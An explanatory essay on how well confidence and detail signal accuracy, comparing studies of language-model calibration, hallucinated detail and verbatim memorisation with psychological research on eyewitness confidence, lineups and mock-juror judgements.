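Confidence rose and fell with accuracy, but by less. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect and have long found it in people. Michael and colleagues attribute it to noise, because confidence that is only loosely connected to accuracy varies less than accuracy does. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) had already reported the same pattern in language models, and found that their confidence responded less to difficulty than people's did.

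On LifeEval, the five models marketed as reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, were much better calibrated than the six ordinary chat models. The reasoning models' average confidence was 53.5%, against an average success probability of 54.2%, while the chat models' was 66.5%, against 52.8%. Across questions, the correlation between stated confidence and the true probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. Claude Haiku 3 did worst, because its stated confidence hardly changed with difficulty, so its overconfidence grew by about ten points for each ten-point increase in difficulty.

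None of the six sets was chosen to test rare facts. Early studies, such as the one that introduced the PopQA questions in 2023, found that models were less accurate on rare facts, so the hard-easy effect gives some reason to expect models to be overconfident about them.

The reasoning models' good results may not carry over to rare facts, however. The wording of a LifeEval question shows how hard it is, since guessing a lifespan to within a year is harder than guessing it to within 20 years. But a question about when somebody was born has the same wording for a president and for a village schoolteacher, so to lower its confidence for the schoolteacher, a model needs some internal sign of how well it has learned the fact.

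### A million articles from memory

Most tests of confidence use short answers, but people often read long ones, and may take the amount of detail as a sign that the model has learned the subject. *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) studied long answers by having three models write roughly 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from their weights. GPT-5-mini wrote about a million of them. In the main runs, each model started with an article on the American engineer Vannevar Bush, then wrote about the subjects linked in that article, then about the subjects linked in those articles, and so on.

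Subjects further from Bush, the starting point, tend to be more obscure. Wikipedia had articles on all ten sampled subjects one link away, but on only 51% of those six links away.

Saeed and Razniewski checked a sample of 2,010 articles. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-nano, took up to ten factual claims from each article and compared them with Wikipedia or, in a separate check, with other reputable websites. It marked each claim as supported, refuted or undecided. The table gives the results for GPT-5-mini's articles on subjects that Wikipedia covers. The last column shows the range of how many claims could be true, from counting all undecided claims as false to counting them all as true.

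| Links from the first article | Supported | Refuted | Undecided | Possible share of true claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% | 94–98% |
| 3 | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% | 80–99% |
| 6 | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% | 56–99% |
| Random sample of all articles | 68.4% | 1.2% | 30.5% | 68–99% |

Saeed and Razniewski take the low and steady share of refuted claims as a sign that the model makes no more false claims about obscure subjects than about famous ones. On this view, the sources lack some facts that the model states correctly.

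A low share of refuted claims on obscure subjects does not establish that the model rarely invents details about them. The checking model could mark a claim as refuted only if a source contradicted it. Suppose GPT-5-mini invents the school that a minor botanist attended. A short Wikipedia article on the botanist probably does not mention any school, so the claim would be undecided. In a follow-up paper, *LLMPEDIA* (2026), Saeed and Razniewski are more cautious and say that the undecided claims may be "long-tail knowledge or plausible hallucination".

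Some of the claims that Wikipedia leaves undecided are true. In GPT-5-mini's article on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Wikipedia supported four of ten claims and left six undecided, and other websites then supported five of those six. But searching more widely did not resolve the undecided claims for most obscure subjects. Among sampled subjects missing from Wikipedia, 28% had no usable source. For the rest, the websites supported 57.6% of the claims, refuted 0.6% and left 41.8% undecided. The lower bound on errors for facts seen only once in training is one reason to expect that some of these undecided claims are false.

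The audit also shows that the amount of detail in an article is weak evidence of its accuracy. The 2,010 articles yielded 20,092 claims, only eight fewer than the maximum of ten per article. Nearly every article, whether its subject was famous or obscure, therefore contained at least ten checkable claims, so the likelihood ratio of that much detail is close to 1. This is largely because the instructions asked for articles of about 716 words, the average length on Wikipedia. Saeed and Razniewski also warn that some articles may describe subjects that do not exist.

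In a trial on 500 of GPT-5-mini's articles, raising the model's reasoning effort from minimal to low increased the share of refuted claims in all four set-ups the researchers tested. In the set-up used for the main study, the share rose from 4.5% to 8.2%. The researchers suggest that the longer reasoning added speculative detail.

### Confidence in single claims

A long answer usually mixes true and false claims. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) examined whether seven open models' confidence could be used to identify the false ones. In one test, the models wrote biographies of 500 people, some much better known than others. GPT-4o split each biography into single claims and checked them against Wikipedia and Google results. Each model then rated its confidence in its own claims from 0 to 10.

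The table compares the smallest and largest model of each family on the biographies. Calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between confidence and accuracy.

| Model | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B | 26.8 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3, 70B | 10.6 | 0.73 |
| Mistral, 7B | 44.5 | 0.65 |
| Mistral, 8x7B | 15.3 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2, 7B | 41.5 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2, 72B | 11.4 | 0.72 |

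The larger models had far lower calibration errors but were only slightly better at separating true claims from false ones. Checking how often a claim reappears when the model writes the biography again separated them better, with an AUC of about 0.80 to 0.84.

Confidence was generally better calibrated for whole answers than for the claims inside them. This can happen because averaging hides errors in the confidence assigned to individual claims. If seven of a biography's ten claims are true and the model's average confidence is 70%, the biography as a whole looks perfectly calibrated, even if the model is most confident in the three false claims.

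These results come from older models, and GPT-4o's checks can be wrong. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) avoids faulty checking with a benchmark called SALT, whose tasks have one exact answer that a program can compute, such as multiplying two matrices. The study tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, and mainly measured their internal confidence.

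The model's confidence separated right from wrong fairly well for larger pieces, such as a whole row of a matrix, but largely failed to do so for single entries. Its probabilities might show that one row was more likely to contain an error than another without showing which number was wrong. A mistake early in an answer also made later mistakes more likely.

Amit and colleagues also found that reasoning made answers more accurate but made confidence less reliable for ranking right answers above wrong ones. In LifeEval, the reasoning models' confidence followed the true probabilities much more closely than the chat models' did. The studies measured different things, which may explain the apparent conflict. LifeEval used percentages that the models stated, on questions whose difficulty was visible, and its reasoning models differed from its chat models in many other ways.

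Michael and colleagues describe an effect that may explain part of the difference. If a model's reasoning ends with "therefore the answer should be C", then C becomes a very probable next word, whether or not the reasoning was sound. The probability then reflects how well the answer matches the reasoning, and is a weaker sign of whether the answer is true. Nobody has shown that this effect lowered the rankings in SALT, but it is a reason to be cautious about the internal confidence of models that reason before they answer.

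SALT's tasks are puzzles, and a wrong matrix entry is a calculation error rather than a gap in what the model has learned. SALT therefore supports only a limited conclusion about rare facts, which is that even someone who could see a model's probabilities might not be able to use them to identify the one false date in a paragraph of true ones.

### When the amount recalled matches the amount learned

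Detail would be good evidence of knowledge if a model wrote more when it had learned more, and stopped when it had nothing left to recall. In *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that some models can learn to do this. The researchers invented thousands of diarists, gave each one between one and eight short diary entries, and trained small open models on the entries. They asked the models to recall everything a diarist had written, and counted an answer as correct only if it contained the right number of entries with no errors.

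Models that were too small, or had too little training data, recalled an apparently random number of entries, leaving some out or inventing extra ones. The length of such a model's answer is no evidence of how many entries a diarist wrote, because the model is as likely to list five for a diarist who wrote two as for one who wrote five. Larger models usually recalled the right number. OPT-125M (125 million weights) gave fully correct answers for 92% of diarists when it trained on 32,000 of them, while two other small models did so for 22% and 13%. Asking for more entries did not make errors more common.

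This is the best evidence among these studies that the amount of detail can track what a model has learned, but the conditions were favourable. For 90% of the diarists, the training data included the question with its complete answer, so the models had many examples of where to stop. Every diarist had written at least one entry, so the experiment never tested what a model does when asked about somebody it has learned nothing about, which is when invented detail misleads people most. The diaries also followed a fixed template, and Prato and colleagues say further work must establish whether the result extends to ordinary topics from pretraining.

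An assistant is trained quite differently. Its developers rarely know how much it has learned about a given subject, so they cannot easily supply examples that stop at the right point. Users and developers also specify how long answers should be, as in the instructions for the encyclopedia articles.

### Exact recall of a long text

When a model reproduces a long passage word for word without access to a copy, that is very strong evidence that it learned the passage in training. Researchers who study memorisation rely on this. For example, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) counts a passage as extracted only if it is long enough that the model is unlikely to have produced it by chance.

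Suppose a model that had never seen a 50-token passage would guess each next token correctly half the time, which is generous for distinctive prose. (Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model writes one at a time.) Its chance of getting all 50 right would be 0.5^50, or about one in a quadrillion. Suppose also that a model that had learned the passage would reproduce it only 1% of the time. An exact reproduction would still be about ten trillion times more likely from the model that had learned the passage.

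Some models seem to have learned whole books this way. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) estimated the probability that models would continue passages from 200 books with the exact next 50 tokens. The 70-billion-weight versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 appeared to have memorised most of several books and all of a few. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reported near-verbatim copies of two entire novels, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984*, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

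Memorisation varies greatly from one book to another. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) compared two novels from the 1920s. The models had memorised much of *The Great Gatsby* but hardly any of Virginia Woolf's *Orlando*, although the largest version of Llama 2 had memorised more of *Orlando* than the smaller ones. Long exact recall of an obscure text is therefore uncommon. Its absence is weak evidence that a model doesn't know about the text, since a model can learn who wrote *Orlando* and what happens in it without being able to recite a page.

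This evidence is strong only once someone has compared the passage with the original. Until then, a reader has only fluent prose in the right style. *Extracting books from production language models* describes many attempts in which the model's text matched the opening of the book and then drifted away from it. Someone without a copy of the book would have trouble finding where the real text ended.

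Exact recall also proves less than it may seem to. A model may have learned a famous paragraph from websites that quote it, without training on the book itself. Reciting the paragraph correctly is then good evidence that the model knows the paragraph, but weak evidence that it knows the rest of the book.

The same reasoning applies to single facts. If a model gives an obscure person's birthday and a parish register confirms it, the match is strong evidence that the model learned something about this person, because a lucky guess is unlikely. Without confirmation, even an exact date is not strong evidence of this.

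## When an eyewitness's confidence predicts accuracy

Police and courts often have to judge an eyewitness's memory without other evidence to confirm it. When a witness picks a man out of a lineup and says she is sure, a jury has to decide how much weight to give her certainty. Psychologists have studied this question since the 1970s, and their answer has changed.

In a modern lineup, police show the witness one suspect among fillers, people they know to be innocent. They usually use photographs and include at least five fillers. To test how well lineups work, researchers show volunteers a staged or filmed crime, then a lineup that includes either the culprit or a similar-looking innocent person in the culprit's place. The researchers know who committed the mock crime, so they can mark every choice as right or wrong.

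### How a weak correlation hid a strong relationship

Experiments in the late 1970s mostly found correlations of 0 to 0.20 between confidence and accuracy, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. In 1995, Sporer, Penrod and colleagues combined 30 experiments and found a correlation of 0.41 among witnesses who picked someone. Courts continued to treat the relationship as weak. In 2005, the Georgia Supreme Court stopped endorsing an instruction that let jurors consider a witness's certainty, and in 2012 the Connecticut Supreme Court described the relationship as "at best a weak correlation".

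Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, argue that jurors need to know how likely an identification is to be right when the witness has a given level of confidence, and that the correlation between confidence and accuracy does not measure this. Juslin, Olsson and Winman (1996) had shown that the correlation can be low even when calibration is perfect. Suppose 100 witnesses say they are 70% sure and 70 of them are right, while another 100 say they are 90% sure and 90 are right. These witnesses are perfectly calibrated, but the correlation is only 0.25, because all of them are fairly confident and both groups contain many right answers and some wrong ones.

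Researchers then began to plot accuracy at each level of confidence. In an experiment that Brewer and Wells published in 2006, witnesses who were 90–100% confident were right 84.9% of the time, and those who were 0–20% confident were right 26.6% of the time. In the same data, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was only 0.32 for one of the two people the witnesses had to identify and 0.36 for the other.

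These percentages count choosing a filler as an error. But police know that the fillers are innocent and will not charge them, so a jury normally hears only from witnesses who picked the suspect. Wixted and Wells illustrate the difference with invented data on 30 witnesses who each chose someone. The table, calculated from their data, shows how accuracy changes when filler choices are excluded.

| Confidence (1 to 5) | Witnesses who chose anyone | Share right | Witnesses who chose the suspect | Share right |
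|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 33% | 4 | 50% |
| 2 | 8 | 38% | 5 | 60% |
| 3 | 4 | 50% | 3 | 67% |
| 4 | 7 | 71% | 6 | 83% |
| 5 | 5 | 80% | 4 | 100% |

The correlation between confidence and accuracy is 0.36 for all 30 witnesses and 0.39 for the 22 who chose the suspect, yet every suspect identification made with the highest confidence is right. Real data show the same pattern. Wixted and Wells obtained the original records of three experiments from the 1995 analysis. The correlation in these experiments averaged 0.37, but suspect identifications were right 61.4% of the time at the lowest confidence and 97.0% at the highest.

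A correlation, like an AUC, describes how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones across a whole group. Even when the correlation is weak, a particular level of confidence can be strong evidence of accuracy if very few mistaken witnesses reach it.

### Why confidence and accuracy rise together

Psychologists explain the relationship between confidence and accuracy with signal-detection theory. Each face in a lineup matches the witness's memory to some degree. The culprit's face created the memory, so it is usually the only one that matches strongly. The witness chooses a face if the match passes a threshold, and reports high confidence if it passes a higher one. Confidence and accuracy rise together because both depend on the strength of the match.

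In an illustrative model from Wixted and Wells, 37% of witnesses identify a guilty person with high confidence and 2% identify an innocent person with high confidence, a likelihood ratio of 18.5. For low confidence, the figures are 13% and 9%, a ratio of 1.4.

On this account, a witness with a poor memory should seldom feel a strong match, so she should seldom be confident. Several experiments support this. When volunteers saw the culprit for 5 seconds instead of 90, or waited a week before the lineup, they made more mistakes, but their high-confidence identifications were about as accurate as before. The same was true in another experiment with delays of up to nine months. Poor conditions mainly reduced the number of confident witnesses. This pattern may have limits, since in one study of faces seen from far away, which did not use lineups, the accuracy of confident answers fell to about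 70% at the longest distances.

The timing of the confidence statement also matters. In *Postdictive confidence (but not predictive confidence) predicts eyewitness memory accuracy* (Nguyen, Abed and Pezdek, 2018), 389 online volunteers each saw 20 faces and rated how likely they were to recognise each one later. They then judged whether each of 40 faces was old or new, and rated their confidence in each judgement. These confidence ratings indicated accuracy better than the predictions did. This fits the memory-strength explanation, because people can feel how well a face matches their memory only when they see it again.

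### The five pristine conditions

Confidence is a good guide to accuracy as long as the strength of the match is the main thing that affects it. Wixted and Wells call a lineup procedure pristine if it meets five conditions, which keep out other influences:

- **The lineup contains only one suspect.** A witness who guesses will then usually pick a filler, and the police will know that she is wrong. If everyone in the lineup is a suspect, any guess could lead to a charge.
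- **The suspect does not stand out.** If a witness described a tall man with a moustache and only the suspect has one, she can pick him from her description without recognising his face.
- **The police warn the witness that the culprit may not be there.** This makes her less likely to think she has to choose someone, and so to settle for the closest likeness.
- **The test is double-blind.** The officer running the lineup does not know which person is the suspect, so the officer cannot steer the witness towards him or show approval afterwards.
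- **The officer records the witness's confidence at once.** Later events then cannot raise it before anyone writes it down.

Wixted and Wells averaged the results of 15 experiments that were designed to meet these conditions and measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Suspect identifications made with 90–100% confidence were right 97.1% of the time (94.2% to 99.7% across experiments). Those made with 0–20% confidence were right 63.7% of the time (37.5% to 83.3%).

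About half of the lineups in these experiments contained the culprit, so the odds of guilt were about even before the witness chose. The likelihood ratio is therefore about the same as the odds of guilt after the witness identifies the suspect, which are about 33 for a high-confidence identification (97.1 ÷ 2.9) and about 1.75 for a low-confidence one (63.7 ÷ 36.3). On the Forensic Science Regulator's scale, a high-confidence identification makes guilt "more probable" and a low-confidence one does not help to decide whether the suspect is guilty. These ratios measure the combined evidence from the witness's choice of the suspect and their confidence in that choice.

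Real police lineups may contain the culprit less than half the time. The next table applies the two ratios to different starting points.

| Share of lineups that contain the culprit | Chance of guilt after a high-confidence identification | Chance of guilt after a low-confidence identification |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 64% |
| 35% | 95% | 49% |
| 10% | 79% | 16% |

The middle row matches an estimate that Wixted and others made for Houston's police by fitting a signal-detection model to the results of real lineups. The figure may be lower for other police forces. In a national survey, more than a third of US investigators believed they needed no evidence against a person before putting them in a lineup.

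The Houston study also allows a rough estimate of accuracy outside the laboratory. Nobody knew for certain which suspects were guilty, but the researchers could use the fillers to estimate how often witnesses picked an innocent suspect. Witnesses made 72 high-confidence identifications of suspects and 17 of fillers. Each lineup had five fillers, so witnesses should mistakenly pick an innocent suspect about a fifth as often as they pick a filler, or about three times. That would leave 69 of the 72 suspect identifications correct, or 96%.

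This estimate depends on the lineups being fair. To check this, the researchers showed 30 of the lineups to 49 people who had not seen the crimes and asked them to pick out the suspect from a description alone. They succeeded 18% of the time, close to the 17% expected from guessing among six people.

### How confidence rises without a better memory

Wells and Bradfield showed in 1998 that a remark from the person running the lineup can make a mistaken witness much more confident. In experiments of this kind, a witness identifies the wrong person, hears something like "Good, you identified the suspect," and then says how confident she was when she made the choice. According to Wixted and Wells, a 2014 meta-analysis by Steblay, Wells and Douglass found that such feedback raised mistaken witnesses' confidence by about one standard deviation, which would move a typical witness above roughly 84%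 of those who heard no feedback.

Feedback raises confidence less in witnesses who are right, so it narrows the gap in confidence between right and wrong identifications. In the signal-detection example, suppose feedback raised the share of high-confidence identifications from 37% to 45% for guilty suspects and from 2% to 10% for innocent ones. The likelihood ratio of high confidence would fall from 18.5 to 4.5.

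Witnesses are poor judges of whether feedback has influenced them. In Wells and Bradfield's study, those who said the feedback had not influenced them were influenced as much as the others. Feedback also made witnesses say they had seen the culprit better and paid more attention.

The person running a lineup may give a witness feedback without either of them noticing. In 2001, Garrioch and Brimacombe led some volunteer lineup administrators to believe that the culprit was in a particular position, although the culprit was never there. Witnesses who picked that position were much more confident than witnesses whose administrators had no such belief. All the administrators followed a script and thought they had given no feedback, and 95% of the witnesses thought they had received none.

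An unfair lineup can produce false confidence even if no one says anything to the witness. Wetmore and others compared fair lineups with ones in which an innocent suspect stood out. At the highest confidence rating, suspect identifications were right 100% of the time in the fair lineups and 80% in the unfair ones. Colloff, Wade and Strange showed people a culprit with a distinctive feature, such as a black eye. When only the suspect in the lineup had the feature, high-confidence identifications were about 66% accurate, compared with about 86% when everyone had it or the researchers covered it up. That 86% is well below the average in the pooled experiments, and Wixted and Wells could find no obvious reason, so a fair lineup may not always be enough to make high confidence a reliable sign of accuracy.

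Confidence can also grow between the first identification and the trial. In the United States, Jennifer Thompson looked at police photographs for nearly five minutes before choosing Ronald Cotton and saying, "I think this is the guy." She became more confident after the police made remarks confirming her choice, and in 1985 she identified him in court as the man who had raped her. He spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. In a newspaper article in 2000, Thompson recalled being "completely confident" when she first chose his photograph.

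Brandon Garrett, a law professor, reviewed the first 250 people in the United States whom DNA tests cleared after conviction. As Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues (2020) report in *Convicting with confidence?*, mistaken identifications contributed to 190 of the convictions (76%). Garrett obtained trial records for 161 of these, and nearly all the witnesses had been highly confident in court. The records also contained earlier warning signs:

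- in 64 cases (40%), a witness had first picked a filler, a different suspect or nobody
- in 34 cases (21%), a witness testified to having been unsure at first
- in 15 cases (9%), a witness had said they never saw the culprit's face

At least one of these problems appeared in 91 of the 161 cases (57%). Witnesses who are confident in court can therefore make serious errors, but the sample contains only wrongful convictions, so it cannot be used to estimate how often confident witnesses are wrong.

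### The dispute over relying on confidence

Researchers disagree about how much weight an eyewitness's high confidence at the first identification deserves in real cases. Both sides agree that low confidence at that point is a warning that the identification may be wrong, and that jurors should distrust confidence first expressed in court.

Elizabeth Loftus, whose experiments showed how easily misleading information can change memories, wrote in 1979 that high confidence was no guarantee of anything. In *If I’m Certain, Is It True?*, Loftus and Greenspan (2017) welcome the new findings but ask how often police meet the pristine conditions. They used a late 2011 survey of 619 US police agencies, in which about 84% of agencies warned witnesses that the culprit might not be in a photo lineup and 69% allowed only one suspect per lineup. But only about 31% of photo lineups were double-blind, and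 agencies documented the witness's confidence for 76% of identifications. Practice has probably improved since, because many states have adopted reforms.

Mickes, Clark and Gronlund (2017), in *Distilling the Confidence-Accuracy Message*, worry that courts will ignore useful evidence because police missed one of the pristine conditions for a lineup. Confidence may still be informative when conditions are not pristine. They point out that even in unfair lineups, more confident identifications were more accurate, although the most confident witnesses made more errors than in fair lineups. In one of their own experiments, 93% of suspect identifications were correct whether or not the witnesses had been told that the culprit might be absent.

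Mickes and colleagues also cite an experiment in which the lineup administrator steered witnesses towards the suspect. Witnesses who gave in and chose an innocent person were less confident than usual, so their confidence still helped to indicate the error. But Garrioch and Brimacombe found that an administrator's expectations raised confidence in a wrong choice. The results may differ because pressure before a choice can leave a witness doubtful, while approval afterwards reassures her.

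In 2018, Wixted, Mickes and Fisher argued that a witness's initial confidence can indicate accuracy in descriptions of events as well as in lineups. Berkowitz and Frenda (2018), in *Rethinking the Confident Eyewitness*, objected that real cases may seldom meet the required conditions. Wixted, Mickes and Fisher replied in *In the DNA Exoneration Cases, Eyewitness Memory Was Not the Problem* that their critics had no direct evidence that first memory tests are unreliable when conditions are less than pristine. That is a fair point, but a lack of evidence that such tests are unreliable does not show that they are reliable, and the experiments on unfair lineups give a specific reason for caution.

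Berkowitz and colleagues then criticised what they call the "confidence trumps all" message, starting with Wixted's use of the DNA cases. Wixted told a New York jury in 2019 that in all 91 cases with records, the witness had not been confident on the first test. But the 91 cases include witnesses who picked someone else or never saw the culprit's face. Only 34 involved stated doubt, which the witnesses recalled at trial. Police had recorded the whole identification procedure in just four of the 161 cases.

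Berkowitz and colleagues have the better argument on this point, because nobody can recover a confidence level that the police did not write down. Wixted's broader claim still has some support. In 64 of the cases, the witness first picked a filler, a different suspect or nobody, which is evidence that the defendant did not match the witness's memory well.

Their second objection is that a memory can change before the first lineup. A shop assistant who has been attacked might see a suspect's photograph in a newspaper, become convinced that he is the attacker, and later pick him from a perfectly run lineup with complete confidence. His face would match her memory strongly, but partly because she had seen it in the newspaper. In 321 of 703 exonerations that involved eyewitness error (46%), an eyewitness's memory first led police to the innocent person.

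Berkowitz and colleagues also note that confidence predicts accuracy less well for young children and for adults over 40. In one set of studies, people who were poor at recognising faces were right only about 60% of the time when they were 100% confident. Confidence, the speed of the choice and the witness's skill at recognising faces together predicted accuracy better than confidence alone.

Wixted and others responded in *Doing right by the eyewitness evidence* (2022), and Garrett, Berkowitz and Loftus replied in *Eyewitness Confidence May Not Be Ready for the Courts* (2022). BBC Science Focus' *Decades of research say eyewitness testimony can't be trusted* reports that many researchers now agree with Wixted, while Loftus says he overstates memory's accuracy. To settle the matter, researchers would need a large sample of real cases in which police recorded the witness's initial confidence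 and other evidence later established who was guilty. Berkowitz and colleagues say that no database records even how many arrests and trials rely on eyewitnesses.

### Recalling details

Wixted and Wells included only studies of face recognition and left out memory for details. A language model recalling something from its weights is more like a witness describing what happened than one choosing from the faces in a lineup, because it has to produce the details itself.

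In a lineup, police can discard any choice of a filler as a known mistake, but they have no such check on a witness who recalls that the car was green. The closer comparison for free recall is therefore the accuracy of all lineup choices, including fillers. For highly confident witnesses in Brewer and Wells's experiment, that was about 85%, compared with 97% for suspect identifications alone. Even 85% may be too high for free recall, because a witness can be wrong about an event in far more ways than about a lineup.

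Confidence in a recalled detail may also depend on how easily it comes to mind. In experiments, witnesses became more confident when they expected cross-examination and prepared for it. Wixted and Wells suggest that rehearsing an event makes the memory more vivid and easier to retrieve, so it seems truer even if it is false.

A witness describing an event in her own words can show the limits of her memory in ways that a lineup choice does not allow. Gronlund and Benjamin (2018) note that witnesses can answer vaguely or precisely, hesitate, or say that they don't know. These signals help only if witnesses use them when their memory is weak. Jurors may also draw conclusions from how much detail a witness gives.

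Psychologists disagree less about recall than the dispute over lineups might suggest. In *Reasons to Doubt the Reliability of Eyewitness Memory*, Wade, Nash and Lindsay (2018) accept the general argument that confident reports are usually accurate when the memory is uncontaminated and the interview is suitable. But they say that psychologists know much less about how best to obtain descriptions than about how best to run lineups, and that other influences may corrupt a memory before even a good interview begins.

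A recent medical experiment found only a weak relationship between witnesses' confidence and the accuracy of their recall. Doctors often rely on witnesses to work out why someone lost consciousness, because the patient may remember little. For *Do witnesses of functional/dissociative seizures recall them accurately?*, Noble, Lane and colleagues (2026) showed 300 UK adults a nearly seven-minute video of a woman having a functional seizure, which can resemble an epileptic seizure but needs different treatment. They later asked the participants 15 questions about what had happened, such as whether the woman's eyes were closed, and compared the answers with the consensus of five neurologists.

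| Time of test | Average share of questions right | Average confidence (1 to 9) | Correlation between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 9 minutes later | 67.0% | not asked | – |
| 2 weeks later | 58.8% | 5.8 | 0.16 |
| 7 weeks later | 53.4% | 4.9 | 0.33 |

Witnesses forgot some of the details that can help doctors tell the two kinds of seizure apart. Soon afterwards, about 85% correctly reported that the woman's eyes had been closed, but only 41% did so after seven weeks. Noble and colleagues conclude that doctors should not treat a witness's confidence as a measure of reliability. In an earlier experiment with a video of an epileptic seizure, the same group also found that confidence was a poor guide to reliability.

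These correlations need the same caution as those from the early lineup studies, because they do not show how accurate the most confident witnesses were. Fifteen questions are also a rough measure of one person's memory. If every witness had a 59% chance of getting each question right, luck alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. The standard deviation at two weeks was 12.5, so the witnesses' memories may have differed too little for confidence to predict who was more accurate. At seven weeks it was 15.2, and the correlation was higher. The group that waited longer remembered less and was also less confident on average.

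Each witness in the experiment gave a single confidence rating for all 15 answers, because the researchers did not want to keep interrupting people as they tried to remember. The experiment therefore does not test confidence in individual details. A witness may have been sure, and right, that the woman's eyes were closed but unsure how her head moved, and a single rating cannot show that difference. The ratings also concerned answers to set questions, not details the witnesses had chosen to mention.

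## What detail and vividness say about a witness's memory

A witness who remembers what a customer was buying when a robbery began seems to have a good memory, so a juror may trust her more when she identifies the robber. Some experiments have tested whether extra detail makes a witness more persuasive, and others whether witnesses who remember more details are more likely to pick out the right person.

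### How trivial details persuade jurors

In *Degree of Detail of Eyewitness Testimony and Mock Juror Judgments*, Bell and Loftus (1988) gave volunteers written court cases in which two eyewitnesses contradicted each other. In the first case, a car had hit a pedestrian. The more detailed one side's account was compared with the other's, the more it influenced the volunteers' views of who was credible and how to divide the blame.

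The second case was a robbery and murder in a convenience store. In one version, a prosecution witness said that the robber had taken "a few store items" before the shooting. In another, the witness listed a six-pack of Diet Pepsi, Kleenex and Tylenol. *The Limited Diagnosticity of Criminal Trials* (Simon, 2011) reports that the list raised the witness's believability from 40 to 54 on a 100-point scale and the conviction rate from 11% to 29%, although what the robber took had no bearing on who he was. Bell and Loftus examined the volunteers' reasons and found that some had inferred that the more detailed witness had a better memory of both the details and the offender.

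Bell's *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?* describes two more experiments that the pair published in 1989. In the first, details about items a customer had dropped before the crime still affected judgements of guilt. In the second, the detail came from a defence witness, who said that the defendant was not the culprit and that the culprit had dropped either "a few store items" or "a box of Milk Duds and a can of Diet Pepsi". The prosecution witness always said "a few store items", but in some versions she also admitted she could not remember what they were.

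When she made this admission, 47% of the mock jurors voted guilty if the defence witness was vague and 6% if that witness named the two products. Without the admission, the details had no statistically significant effect. Bell takes this as a sign that details persuade people by suggesting a better memory. A witness who says "a few store items" may remember them and see no reason to list them. Once she admits that she has forgotten, the other witness's memory looks better.

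### Why the effect does not always appear

Heath, Grannemann and colleagues (1997), in *Effects of Detail in Eyewitness Testimony on Decisions by Mock Jurors*, tested whether the kind of detail a witness gives matters. They first had 50 students list or rate typical convenience-store purchases. Another 283 students then read about a robbery trial in which two opposing witnesses mentioned typical items, unusual items or no particular items. When only one witness gave details, students rated that witness more favourably, whether the items were typical or unusual.

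An unusual detail should be stronger evidence that a witness remembers than a typical one. A witness who has forgotten what a customer was carrying could guess a soft drink and often be right, but would hardly ever guess a jar of olives. Yet a typical detail was enough to improve the ratings.

Other studies found no effect. In 1994, Bell and Jones reported four studies in which minor details made no significant difference to how honest a witness seemed. In *The Influence of Perceived Memory and Perceived Confidence of Eyewitnesses*, Jones (1994) varied the amount of trivial detail separately from the strength of the witness's memory and the witness's confidence. The amount of detail did not affect judgements of the defendant's guilt or of the witness's accuracy, competence or consistency. Simon also cites a 1993 study by Kerri Pickel as contrary evidence.

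Some of these results may be compatible. Bell and Jones asked about honesty, whereas the earlier volunteers seemed to draw conclusions about memory, and a juror can think a witness is forgetful without thinking she is a liar. In Jones's experiment, the mock jurors had other information about the witness's memory, so the details may have added little. The effect may also be small enough that some studies missed it by chance.

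The experiments show that a few irrelevant details can change how people judge a witness and sometimes how they vote, especially when the opposing witness cannot give similar details. They don't show that this happens reliably, or how large the effect would be in a real trial. In several of the experiments, volunteers read short summaries, where a brand name stands out more than it would in days of testimony.

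### Whether witnesses who remember more details identify the right person

Gary Wells and Michael Leippe tested the jurors' inference in 1981 by comparing witnesses' memory for peripheral details, meaning details other than the culprit's appearance, with their choices from a lineup. Cutler, Penrod and Martens (1987), in *The Reliability of Eyewitness Identification*, give the average number of details, out of 11, that each group remembered correctly:

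| Witness's decision | Details remembered |
|---|---|
| Identified the culprit | 6.36 |
| Identified the wrong person | 8.50 |
| Identified nobody | 5.11 |

The witnesses who picked the wrong person remembered about two more details than those who picked the right one. In a second experiment, mock jurors trusted a witness's identification less if the witness had made mistakes about peripheral details. Cutler and colleagues say jurors should do the opposite.

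The usual explanation is that attention is limited. A witness who spends a few seconds looking at the shelves and the weapon has less time to study the robber's face. She can then describe the scene well and still identify the wrong man.

Cutler and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 165 students, who watched a video of a robbery and later tried to pick the robber out of an eight-person lineup. The students also answered three questions about peripheral details: how many people the victim had met before the robbery, what colour her sweater was, and which hand held the weapon. Those who remembered more details again tended to be less accurate in the lineup, but the correlation was only −0.21, which means that memory for details accounted for about 4% of the variation in accuracy.

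Some of the other results fit the attention explanation. When the robber wore a hat that hid his hair, accuracy in the lineup fell from 45% to 27%, while memory for details was slightly better, though not quite statistically significantly. Students who watched an outdoor mugging were right in the lineup 17% of the time, compared with 55% for those who watched a liquor store robbery, but the mugging group remembered the details better. Cutler and colleagues suggest that people who cannot see a face well look at other things instead.

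Another result fits the trade-off explanation less well. The researchers told half of the students to concentrate on faces and the other half to concentrate on objects. Concentrating on faces raised lineup accuracy from 28% to 44%. A simple trade-off would predict that it also reduced memory for peripheral details, but it did not do so significantly. Many students did not follow the instruction, and three questions are a crude test of memory, so this is only weak evidence against the explanation.

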